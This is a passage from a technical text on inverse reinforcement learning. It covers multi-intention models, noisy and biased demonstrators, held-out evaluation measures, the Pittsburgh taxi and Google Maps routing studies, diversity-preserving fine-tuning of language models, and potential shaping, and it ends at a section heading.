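In the earlier example of people walking past a pillar on either side, a policy that always goes left has a mutual information of zero. If one code means left and the other right, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Extra jitter can raise an entropy bonus enough to make up for a dropped side, but it does not raise the mutual information if it is the same under both codes. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) uses both an entropy term and a mutual information term, each with its own weight.

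However, any recognisable difference satisfies the mutual information term. A policy could go left under both codes and walk faster under one. Counting the sides taken under each code would reveal this.

InfoGAIL returns a policy for each code but, like GAIL, does not return a usable reward. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a code to adversarial IRL, which does learn a reward, and applies the method to two chemical reactors that run in several operating modes. The modes can differ in dynamics as well as targets, so different behaviour in two modes may not reflect different aims.

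### How many goals?

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of assuming the wrong number of goals. They trained simulated robots to behave in three or six ways and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. They ran Ess-InfoGAIL, a successor to InfoGAIL that needs a few labelled demonstrations, with 3, 6 and 12 codes. The scores below are averages over five runs and measure agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect.

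| Robot (true number of behaviours) | 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | Clustering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The last column is Mone and colleagues' own method, which groups trajectories by how similar their movements are, without being told the number of groups, and then learns a reward for each group. On Pusher and Hopper, a standard clustering algorithm applied to the raw trajectories also scored 1.00 when given the correct number of groups, so the more elaborate method matters mainly when behaviours overlap.

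On Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target, their method found twelve groups instead of six, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down for each target. Mone and colleagues count this as a strength, since it lets a user choose the elbow position. For inferring goals, though, the split is a mistake, because the true reward depends only on the fingertip. A reward learned from elbow-up movements alone penalises elbow-down movements. The average distance between these rewards and the true one was 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes scored 0.62. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target brought the distance down to 0.54.

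Maximum entropy IRL can use one reward per target without splitting the demonstrations by movement, because it gives paths with equal reward equal probability. Clustering by movement can therefore make indifference between paths look like a difference in goals. If two groups' rewards differ only in how to reach the same result, it makes sense to merge the groups and refit.

### Goals that change during a trip

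A thirsty mouse heads for water, drinks, and then goes home. A mixture that assigns each whole trajectory to one goal can't represent this, so researchers who study animals let the goal change within a trajectory. In 2022, Ashwood and colleagues proposed a reward that changes smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses separate goals and abrupt switches. In that model, the chance of switching depends only on the current goal, so it can't represent an animal that gives up after several failures.

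In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps, to set the probability of each goal at each step. They tested it on recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and held out a fifth of them at a time.

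With three goals, the model's log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 per step, meaning it typically assigned a probability of 52 per cent to the move the mouse made. With one goal, the log-likelihood was −0.87, or 42 per cent. An earlier switching model, SWIRL, reached −0.73. The three recovered goals look like seeking water, going home and exploring.

The maps of the three goals are plausible, but the test scores may be inflated. The network that assigns the goals takes the current action as an input. Suppose an agent turns left or right by tossing a coin, and the model has a "left" goal and a "right" goal. The network can always assign the goal that matches the turn it was given, so the model appears to predict the coin perfectly. If Sheng and colleagues computed the test scores with these inputs, adding goals could raise the scores even where no goals exist. The scores did rise with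 every added goal, up to the maximum of six, both for the mice and for recordings of a robot arm. Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the mice partly because the labyrinth has two obvious ones, and they warn that too many goals break trajectories into pieces that can't be interpreted. A fairer test would predict each action from earlier steps only.

In their simulated test, the true rewards are known. An agent on a five-by-five grid heads for a goal but may give up and return to the start, which becomes more likely each time it meets a barrier. The table gives the average error in the value of each state under the two true rewards.

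| Model | Reaching the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewards, recurrent network | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| One reward, causal entropy | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| One reward, inverse action-value iteration | 2.1 | 6.7 |

The last row shows an older method that the two-reward model uses to compute each of its rewards. Used alone, this method learned the main goal slightly better than the two-reward model did, but it missed the other goal. The causal-entropy model did poorly on both goals. The second reward helped with giving up, but a large error remained.

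A reward that can change at every step explains any behaviour, so every method of this kind has to limit switching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the rewards that explain the behaviour while switching as few times as possible. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid switches in the mouse experiment.

### Demonstrators of differing skill

People can share a goal and differ in how reliably they pursue it. Suppose a careful driver takes the road that is one minute faster on 88 per cent of trips, and a careless driver does so on 62 per cent. Fitting one model to equal numbers of trips from each driver gives a weight of −1.11 per minute. If the gap between the roads grows to three minutes, this model predicts that 3 per cent of trips will take the slower road. The actual figure is 9 per cent, nearly all from the careless driver.

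The usual remedy is to fit one shared reward and a separate temperature for each demonstrator. The data determine these temperatures only relative to each other, so the user has to fix one of them. Separate temperatures are enough for drivers whose separately fitted weights differ only in scale, like the earlier pair of commuters. If one driver dislikes turns and another likes them, they need different rewards, because no choice of temperatures can account for both.

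In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this remedy. They consider one good demonstrator and many bad ones, each choosing between a right and a wrong action. The user sets each demonstrator's temperature in advance, based on a stated limit on how far that demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best.

Suppose the good demonstrator takes the right action 99 per cent of the time and has a temperature of 0.2, while the bad ones always take the wrong action and have a temperature of 2. Each demonstrator contributes equally to the likelihood. With nine bad demonstrators, the fitted reward still favours the right action, but with ten it favours the wrong one. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can always outweigh the good one, whatever fixed rule sets the temperatures.

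Their alternative keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short by no more than their stated limit. If the actions' rewards can differ by at most 1 and the good demonstrator's limit is 0.01, no remaining reward can favour the wrong action by more than about 0.01. Bad demonstrators with a limit of 1 don't exclude any rewards, so adding more of them has no effect.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal behaves as if it weren't there. In one test, each new demonstrator knows about one more portal than the last, while in the other, each knows about only one portal, and no two know the same one. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward, so zero is best.

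| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of the five demonstrators called one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. The reward-set method ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. A constant reward would get 50 per cent.

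These results show that a likelihood fit can learn the errors of the majority, but they don't show whether separate temperatures help, because every temperature in the grid test was 1. Someone who always picks the wrong action also isn't a noisy expert, since even the most random soft-optimal agent would pick the right action half the time. The reward-set method depends on limits that a user often won't know.

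Not knowing about a portal also causes systematic error rather than noise. If we know which portals each demonstrator knows about, we can remove the others from that person's available actions and keep the entropy model. The likelihood then no longer counts an unknown portal as one the demonstrator rejected.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Suppose road A takes one minute to a junction and then five minutes in a jam, while road B takes three minutes and then one. Each minute of travel has a reward of −1 for every driver, but drivers look only as far as the junction, which they reach two minutes sooner on A. They therefore take A 88 per cent of the time, although the whole trip is two minutes longer that way. Fitting a model in which drivers plan the whole trip gives a weight of +1 per minute, which has the wrong sign. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct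 it.

If an agent misjudges the odds, the inferred weight will be the wrong size. In the earlier example of a shortcut that ends badly half the time, an agent that takes it on 20 per cent of trips gets a weight of −2.77 on the bad outcome. If the agent believes the risk is only 10 per cent, its real weight is −13.9, so the model would make a very cautious agent look fairly relaxed.

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), show that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Any behaviour fits any reward, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner that maximises a reward behaves like one that minimises the negative of that reward, and a planner that ignores rewards is consistent with every reward. Choosing the simplest explanation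 doesn't help, because some of these absurd combinations are about as simple as the simplest combination that produces the behaviour.

Defenders of the entropy model can reply that every method needs some assumption about planning, and that "mostly right, with random mistakes" is a sensible one. It rules out the planner that minimises reward. For forecasts in the environment that produced the data, it doesn't matter which combination of planner and reward is true. We can also test the planner by giving people a task with a known reward, such as paying them for each minute saved. This reply seems right, but it doesn't rule out drivers who look only to the next junction, because they also do better than chance on most roads.

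In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which wrong assumptions are harmless even with unlimited data. If the temperature in the causal-entropy version is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. But a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change which policy looks best. In a 2024 follow-up, they showed that even slight errors in the behaviour model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

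However, the same work shows that a close relative of the entropy model, which uses ordinary values in place of soft ones, identifies the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. So the demonstrator's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula. A linear reward with a few sensible features has less room to go wrong than the unrestricted rewards these results allow, though the two-road example has only one feature and its sign still came out reversed.

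*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) changes the model of error instead. It assumes that a person draws a complete policy, with better policies more likely, and then keeps to it, so they make the same mistakes repeatedly. Watching someone for a while shows which policies they could be following. In a cooperative cooking game, this model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate human players, with far less human data.

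Laidlaw and Dragan's model takes the reward as known, so it doesn't replace IRL. The maximum entropy model can also represent personal habits if the state includes the person's earlier choices. Laidlaw and Dragan's model makes better policies more likely, so it assigns a low probability to a mistake that greatly reduces reward, even if nearly everyone makes it. It therefore suits individual quirks better than shared errors, such as failing to look past the next junction.

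To correct a shared mistake, we have to model it in the planner and collect data that can reveal it. Suppose the same short-sighted drivers also choose between two simple roads of two and three minutes, and take the longer one 27 per cent of the time. If we fit a full planner to both choices, with equal numbers of trips for each, its weight is +0.45 per minute. It predicts that drivers take road A 71 per cent of the time and the longer simple road 61 per cent of the time, but the observed figures are 88 and 27 per cent. A planner that considers only the next road segment fits both choices exactly, with a weight of −1. Data from the first choice alone could not have distinguished the two planners.

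### Finding the cause in the residuals

In that last fit, the model underpredicts time on the first pair of roads and overpredicts it by the same amount on the second, so the overall residual is zero. Each cause of variety produces a different pattern when we break the residuals down.

| Cause | Pattern | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No pattern, and drivers rarely take clearly worse roads | Keep the model |
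| Noise | No pattern, but drivers often take clearly worse roads | Keep the model, and don't treat rare choices as preferences |
| Differing skill | Some drivers take the best road more often than predicted, and others less often, whatever the feature | Fit a temperature for each driver |
| Several goals | Drivers have residuals of opposite sign on the same feature | Add the missing circumstance, or fit a mixture |
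| Changing goals | Residuals keep one sign for a stretch of a trip, then reverse | Let the goal switch |
| Shared mistake | All drivers have the same sign, which changes with delay or risk | Change the planner or the assumed beliefs |

A single even split can come from either indifference or noise, so we need a choice with an obviously worse option to tell them apart. At a weight of −0.834 per minute, a driver takes a route five minutes longer only 1.5 per cent of the time. Drivers who almost never take the longer route, but split evenly between the river road and the motorway, are indifferent between those two.

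The spread across drivers is the easiest pattern to test. If each driver makes ten trips, the pooled model of the river road predicts a standard deviation of 1.6 in the number of river trips per driver, but the two groups produce 3.9. An excess like this can also come from differing skill or fixed habits, so the next step is to fit weights for each driver with a penalty that pulls them towards the average. If the weights form separate clusters, a mixture is reasonable. If they vary continuously, a mixture would divide the drivers arbitrarily, and it is better to let each driver's weights vary around a common mean.

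## Testing the model on behaviour it has not seen

A converged fit reproduces the demonstrators' feature averages by construction, so a match on those averages is not evidence that the model is right. A useful test compares the model's predictions with trips left out of the fit, on at least one quantity that the fit did not force to match.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which trips are held out. Holding out random trips shows how well the model predicts new trips by the same drivers. This is a fairly easy test, because a commuter who repeats one route every day appears in both the training and test data. Holding out whole drivers or later months is harder, and closer to how most people would use the model. No split of old data can test how well the model predicts trips after the road network changes.

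### Four measures and how they disagree

The standard measure is held-out log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the held-out trips. With its sign reversed, it is the log loss of earlier sections. On average, a model scores best when it gives every route its true probability, so making the probabilities more extreme or more even than they really are cannot improve the score. The score is mainly useful in comparison with others. For the driver with the 60/30/10 split over three routes, the maximum entropy model has a log loss of 0.901, compared with 1.099 for guessing evenly and 0.898 for using the exact percentages, so it predicts the driver's choices almost as well as possible.

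A weak baseline can make a model look good. Ziebart and colleagues modelled how 12,248 Americans spent a day, and tested the model on a fifth of the data. Encoding a day took 1,200.9 bits when each step was guessed at random from 18 activities, 122.6 bits with a Markov model, which predicts the next activity from the current one, and 118.3 bits with their own model. Almost all of the improvement over random guessing comes from people's tendency to carry on with what they are doing. The 4.3-bit difference between the two models means that theirs made a real day about 20 times as probable, but it also used age, gender and time of day, while the Markov model was the same at every hour.

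A navigation app that recommends one route may care only whether the model's likeliest route is the one people take. That measure ignores every other probability. Here are three models of the same driver:

| Probabilities for the three routes | Likeliest route correct | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 62/27/12 (maximum entropy) | 60% | 0.901 |
| 98/1/1 | 60% | 1.854 |
| 42/43/15 | 30% | 0.963 |

The 98/1/1 model predicts the correct route as often as the maximum entropy model does, but its log loss is far worse than if it had given every route equal probability. The 42/43/15 model has a reasonable log loss but predicts the correct route only half as often as the other two. No model of this driver can predict the correct route more than 60 per cent of the time.

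A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. One can check this on a road network by recording the model's probability for every available turn in the held-out trips, grouping the turns by probability, and comparing each group's average probability with the share of those turns that drivers took. For 400 independent turns at 30 per cent, the standard error of that share is 2.3 percentage points. Turns from the same trip aren't independent, so the real error is larger.

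A calibrated model may still be uninformative. Suppose the driver takes the fastest route on 90 per cent of wet mornings and 30 per cent of dry ones, and half of all mornings are wet. A model that ignores the weather and gives the fastest route a probability of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 95 per cent on wet mornings and 25 per cent on dry ones is off by 5 percentage points in both cases, but its log loss is lower, at 0.48.

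Checking calibration at each choice also doesn't detect errors in how choices combine. In the earlier example of two obstacles, the fitted model is perfectly calibrated at each obstacle, but half of its simulated cars switch sides, which no real car does.

One way to catch this kind of error is to simulate trips from the model and compare them with real ones on a statistic that wasn't a feature. To allow for chance, the tester simulates many data sets of the same size as the real one and counts how often the statistic is at least as extreme as in the real data. For the driver who uses the fastest route on 75 per cent of mornings and the slowest on the rest, the maximum entropy model matches the average of 3.5 minutes but gives the four-minute route a probability of 27 per cent each morning. Under the model, the chance of ten mornings without that route is 4 per cent, which is suspicious,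 and the chance of thirty is less than one in ten thousand. Besides corridor shares, repeated routes and collisions, the spread of trip lengths is a good statistic to check.

### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

The best-known test of the method is the original one, in which Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks. This gave over 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They split the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, so the scores describe fairly orderly trips. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, which is ample for 22 features, and tested on the other 7,403.

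"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared four ways of predicting a route from its origin and destination: the fastest route, the maximum-margin method, the maximum entropy model, and a local model that bases each turn on the value of the best route after it. It scored the local model on both its most likely route and the route with the highest total reward under its learned weights.

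| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Local model, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Local model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's lead is statistically significant on every measure. When used to pick a single route, it beats its best rival by only about one percentage point of distance. The log probabilities differ much more. If the logarithms are natural, the gap of 1.06 means that the model gives a typical real route $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$ times the probability that the local model does, or about one in 940 against one in 2,700. Both results can hold because moving the real route from tenth most likely to second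 improves its log probability without changing which route is most likely. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the local model's deficit to label bias.

The paper's text describes the log probabilities as an average over the training set, but the caption of its results table refers to withheld trips. The later review by the same group repeats the numbers without resolving the discrepancy. The discrepancy hardly matters, because by the reasoning behind Akaike's criterion, fitting 22 weights to 1,850 trips should inflate the training score by only about 22/1,850, or 0.012 nats per trip, which is far smaller than the gap of 1.06.

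A bigger worry is that the two models may have been compared over different sets of routes. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum entropy model within a fixed set of reasonably good paths, whereas the local model gives some probability to every turn, including those that begin absurd detours. If they also computed the log probabilities within that set, the comparison favours their model. A local model that put half its probability on routes outside the set would lose $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats for that reason alone, about two thirds of the gap. The study has no calibration test, which might have helped to show whether the maximum entropy model scored higher because it captured preferences better or because it was limited to fewer routes.

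In an extended version of the model, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. Its predicted routes matched 82.6 per cent of the distance travelled, and in 61.0 per cent of trips the match was at least 90 per cent. That version also had a separate weight for each road segment and was trained on 80 per cent of the trips, so the extra accuracy can't all be attributed to the added context.

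The same test included Markov models, which copy the turns that earlier drivers took on the way to the same part of the city. They matched at most 62.5 per cent of the distance, ten points worse than assuming that everyone takes the fastest route. Dividing the city into smaller destination areas did not help. Inferring a reward should beat copying when, as in Pittsburgh, there are too many combinations of junction and destination for the data to cover.

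### Guessing the destination

A model that gives probabilities to routes can also be run backwards, to infer where a driver is going from the first part of a trip. Suppose the driver has gone from $A$ to $B$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination $d$ is

$$P(d \mid \text{route so far}) \;\propto\; \frac{Z_{B\to d}}{Z_{A\to d}}\,P(d),$$

where $Z_{B\to d}$ adds up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all routes from $B$ to $d$, and $P(d)$ is the destination's probability before the trip began. The reward of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. What remains is how much closer, in soft value, the driver has come to each one.

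Suppose a driver starting at $A$ is equally likely to be going to the station or the airport, and each is ten minutes away by a single route. The driver is then seen at $B$, six minutes from the station and twelve from the airport. With a reward of −0.834 per minute, the odds in favour of the station are $e^{0.834\times 6} \approx 150$ to one. If ten times as many trips went to the airport, the odds would still favour the station by 15 to one.

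Ziebart and colleagues used the model to predict which of five destinations around Pittsburgh a driver was heading for, given only part of the route. In one case a taxi was heading west, which would have been a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. The model divided its probability between the two western ones, mainly according to how common each was in the training data, because the partial route did little to distinguish them.

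In a harder test without a fixed list of destinations, the model's predicted destination was off by an average of 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 km after nine tenths. Ziebart and colleagues compared the model with Predestination, a system that assumes drivers take efficient routes and measures efficiency by travel time. Their model did somewhat better than Predestination near the start and end of trips, and both did much better than a Markov model.

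Destination prediction is a stricter test of the model's probabilities than route matching. Doubling every reward weight leaves the best route unchanged, but in the example it squares the odds, from 150 to 1 to over 22,000 to 1. An overconfident model would assign almost no probability to the true destination after a single unusual turn.

### What Google Maps gained, and from what

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They modelled a road network with 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period, holding out trips by date. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application of IRL to a real problem.

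The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in "route quality" is a relative increase in exact matches, trips on which the recommended route was identical to the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips. The larger improvement, from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and only in nine test cities. Overlap, the road segments common to both routes as a share of those in either, improved less, rising from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent for driving worldwide.

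The driving results from the nine cities show where the improvement came from. The linear reward had 3,900 parameters in its worldwide version. The neural network had 144,000, and a reward with a free weight for every road segment had 360 million.

| Method and reward | Exact match | Overlap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | none |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 45.2% | 69.4% | 4.4 |
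| Maximum entropy, network | 45.4% | 68.6% | 3.7 |
| Maximum entropy, segment weights | 49.2% | 70.9% | 26.7 |
| Maximum entropy, network and segment weights | 50.1% | 70.6% | 2.9 |
| Receding horizon, network and segment weights | 50.3% | 70.9% | 2.9 |

Learning a small linear reward function added 2.5 points to the exact-match rate, using a larger one added another 4.9, and switching to a new method, receding horizon inverse planning, added 0.2. This method treats the driver's choices as random over the next few road segments, as maximum entropy IRL does, and then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. With a horizon of ten segments, it also trained 70 per cent faster. But the 0.2-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.051$), even with 360,000 test trips.

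Scale therefore accounts for most of the gain, part of which came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the baseline sent people on a long, narrow detour. Training offset the error by assigning a large positive reward at the gate. This correction is very useful for recommending routes, but it is not evidence of anyone's preferences, and a weight learned for one segment can't be applied to a road that isn't in the data.

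In the fourth row of the table, replacing the network with segment weights raised exact matches by almost four points but worsened the log loss from 3.7 to 26.7 nats per trip. This means that the model gave a typical real route a probability of about one in 400 billion instead of one in 42. Exact matches were a sensible target for Barnes and colleagues, who wanted the single best route to show a user. A city forecasting how traffic spreads over its streets should use a model from a different row.

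The trips also came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, many of whom were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. A model that matches their behaviour is therefore partly matching earlier recommendations. A higher match rate also does not show that anyone arrived sooner or liked the route better.

### Language models, where anyone can count the variety

Variety in a taxi driver's behaviour is hard to measure because the driver makes each trip only once, under that day's conditions. It is easier to measure in a language model, which can answer the same question a hundred times. Fine-tuning a language model on example responses is also imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are trivial because the chosen token is added to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, maximises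 the likelihood of each token in the examples, so it is behavioural cloning.

Self-BLEU, a common measure of variety, scores how many short word sequences a response shares with other responses to the same prompt, from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more variety. Another measure is the average entropy of the next token. Both would rate random words as highly varied, so neither means much without a measure of quality. Coverage reflects both variety and quality. It is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems, and another solves each problem half the time. Both are right in 50 per cent of attempts, but with ten attempts per problem, the first covers 50 per cent of the problems and the second covers 99.9 per cent.

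Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared supervised fine-tuning with IRL on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and on a version of Google's PaLM2, all far smaller than today's leading models. They rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimises, averaged over the example tokens,

$$-\ln\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \ln\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

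The term in large brackets is the reward implied by the policy and its soft values. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the penalty and leaves only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect fairly cleanly.

On school mathematics problems and news summaries, IQ-Learn gave T5 small gains in task performance and a clearer gain in variety, as measured by Self-BLEU. On English-to-German translation with PaLM2, supervised fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. IQ-Learn without extra samples from the model scored 34.6, using the value of $\lambda$ that did best on separate development data. Another value reached 35.7, but picking it would mean choosing the model by its test score. However, when Wulfmeier and colleagues varied PaLM2's sampling temperature, supervised fine-tuning still gave some of the best trade-offs between accuracy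 and variety at lower levels of accuracy.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward ranked the model's own outputs in the same order as the task's metric. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries of online posts and 0.43 for translation, against −0.05 for fine-tuning in both cases. For mathematics it was only 0.17, perhaps because the metric scores only the final number. These rewards came from a version of IQ-Learn that also trained on samples from the model, which they found important for consistent correlations.

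GAIL was much harder to use. With T5, it had to start from a model already fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, and with PaLM2, its training was very difficult to stabilise. When the discriminator gave only positive rewards, the model often wrote summaries of the maximum length, which is termination bias in a new setting. Adding a likelihood term to the training objective helped.

### When an entropy bonus produces nonsense

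Wulfmeier and colleagues tried a simple way to encourage variety, adding an entropy bonus at every token during supervised fine-tuning. Performance on the mathematics problems dropped sharply as the bonus grew. On news summaries, with a weight of 0.1, the scores of large models trained by likelihood or by GAIL fell so far that they were outside the limits of the chart.

The size of the vocabulary probably explains much of this. Suppose exactly one of 32,000 tokens is right at each step, and let $p$ be its probability. Minimising $-\ln p - 0.1H$ gives $p \approx 0.83$, with the other 17 per cent spread over tokens that are never right. Only 3 per cent of 20-token summaries would then be free of wrong tokens. With four options, as at a road junction, the same entropy bonus would leave the right one with a probability of 99.99 per cent. A small amount of probability adds more entropy when it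 is spread over thousands of bad options, so a bonus that is harmless in a model of drivers can make a language model's output much worse.

Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that IRL does better because it handles entropy over whole responses instead of one token at a time. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also acknowledge that Self-BLEU and entropy can't show whether the extra variety helps in later training.

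*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GEM, a fine-tuning method that preserves entropy. When an example reads "I like coffee", ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability of every alternative to "coffee", including "tea". GEM takes probability mainly from tokens that already have high probability, so it changes the less likely alternatives less. It isn't IRL, because it learns no reward, but its objective includes an entropy term. If the data contain one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, GEM's target at its usual setting is 82 and 18 per cent.

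On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, GEM raised the entropy of the output from 0.42 to 0.76. With one attempt per programming problem, the GEM model scored 32.6 per cent, almost the same as the 32.7 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. With 100 attempts, coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rose from 75.5 to 82.5 per cent. This increase is better evidence of useful variety than a low Self-BLEU, because the extra responses included correct programs that the other model missed. The GEM model also kept more of its earlier abilities, losing an average of 0.3 points over six general tests, compared with 1.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

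Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that training with GEM is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning with a rescaled temperature. If both ran to convergence, ordinary fine-tuning followed by raising the temperature would give the same result as GEM. In practice, fine-tuning stops long before convergence, so the results can differ.

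They fine-tuned several models with five different losses, among them their own, TOFU, which adds weight to tokens that the model underpredicts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on short writing prompts, with quality scored from 0 to 5 by another language model:

| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.5 | 4.2 |
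| Focal loss | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the responses much more alike, as it did for all six models on these prompts. GEM and TOFU recovered over half of the lost variety with little loss of quality. The λ-PR loss, which Verine and colleagues proposed in 2025, produced by far the most varied output but halved the quality, so ranking these methods by Self-BLEU alone would put the worst one first.

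On mathematics, the best loss function depends on how many attempts the user can check. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary fine-tuning solved 60.1 per cent of school problems per attempt, and solved 81.7 per cent at least once over repeated attempts (its coverage). GEM raised the success rate per attempt to 61.5 per cent but cut coverage to 76.2 per cent, the opposite of its effect on Li and colleagues' programming problems. TOFU raised coverage to 88.0 per cent but lowered the success rate to 46.8 per cent, a much larger drop than the slight decline Klypa and Cherednichenko describe overall. GEM is the better choice here for someone who will read one answer, and TOFU for someone who can check many answers and keep a correct one.

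## Carrying the inferred reward to new settings

Every test in the last section scored a model in the same setting that produced its data, but the main reason to infer a reward is to reuse it in other settings. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past sales can't show what a tax cut would do. Economists instead inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and simulated how buyers would respond to other rates. Those simulations are reliable only if the inferred preferences are right, whereas a model can forecast next month's sales under the same tax just by predicting behaviour correctly.

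A setting can be new in three ways. The agent may have a new goal in a familiar world, like a driver heading for a new address. Something, such as a gust of wind, may disturb the agent while it acts. Or the dynamics may change, so that the same action leads somewhere else. Maximum entropy IRL handles these cases very differently, and changed dynamics cause most of the difficulty.

### Potential shaping

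Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Potential shaping changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and pays it back on leaving, so no detour can profit from it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal, and Gleave and Toyer prove the same for soft-optimal policies. Let $Q$ and $V$ be the soft values under $r$. Under $r'$, subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both solves the soft value equations, because

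$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big)\big] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

and the log-sum-exp of the right-hand side over actions is $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The policy depends only on the difference between the two, so $\Phi(s)$ cancels. (For trips that end, the potential must be the same at every possible ending, usually zero.)

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a given policy. At a temperature of one, pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then exactly one reward makes the observed policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value:

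$$r(s,a) = \ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest of these rewards, the logarithm of the observed action probability. Cao and colleagues call an agent with this reward myopic, because every future is worth zero and only the next action matters. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) learns the same function if nothing separates the reward from the shaping.

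### A perfect fit that transfers badly

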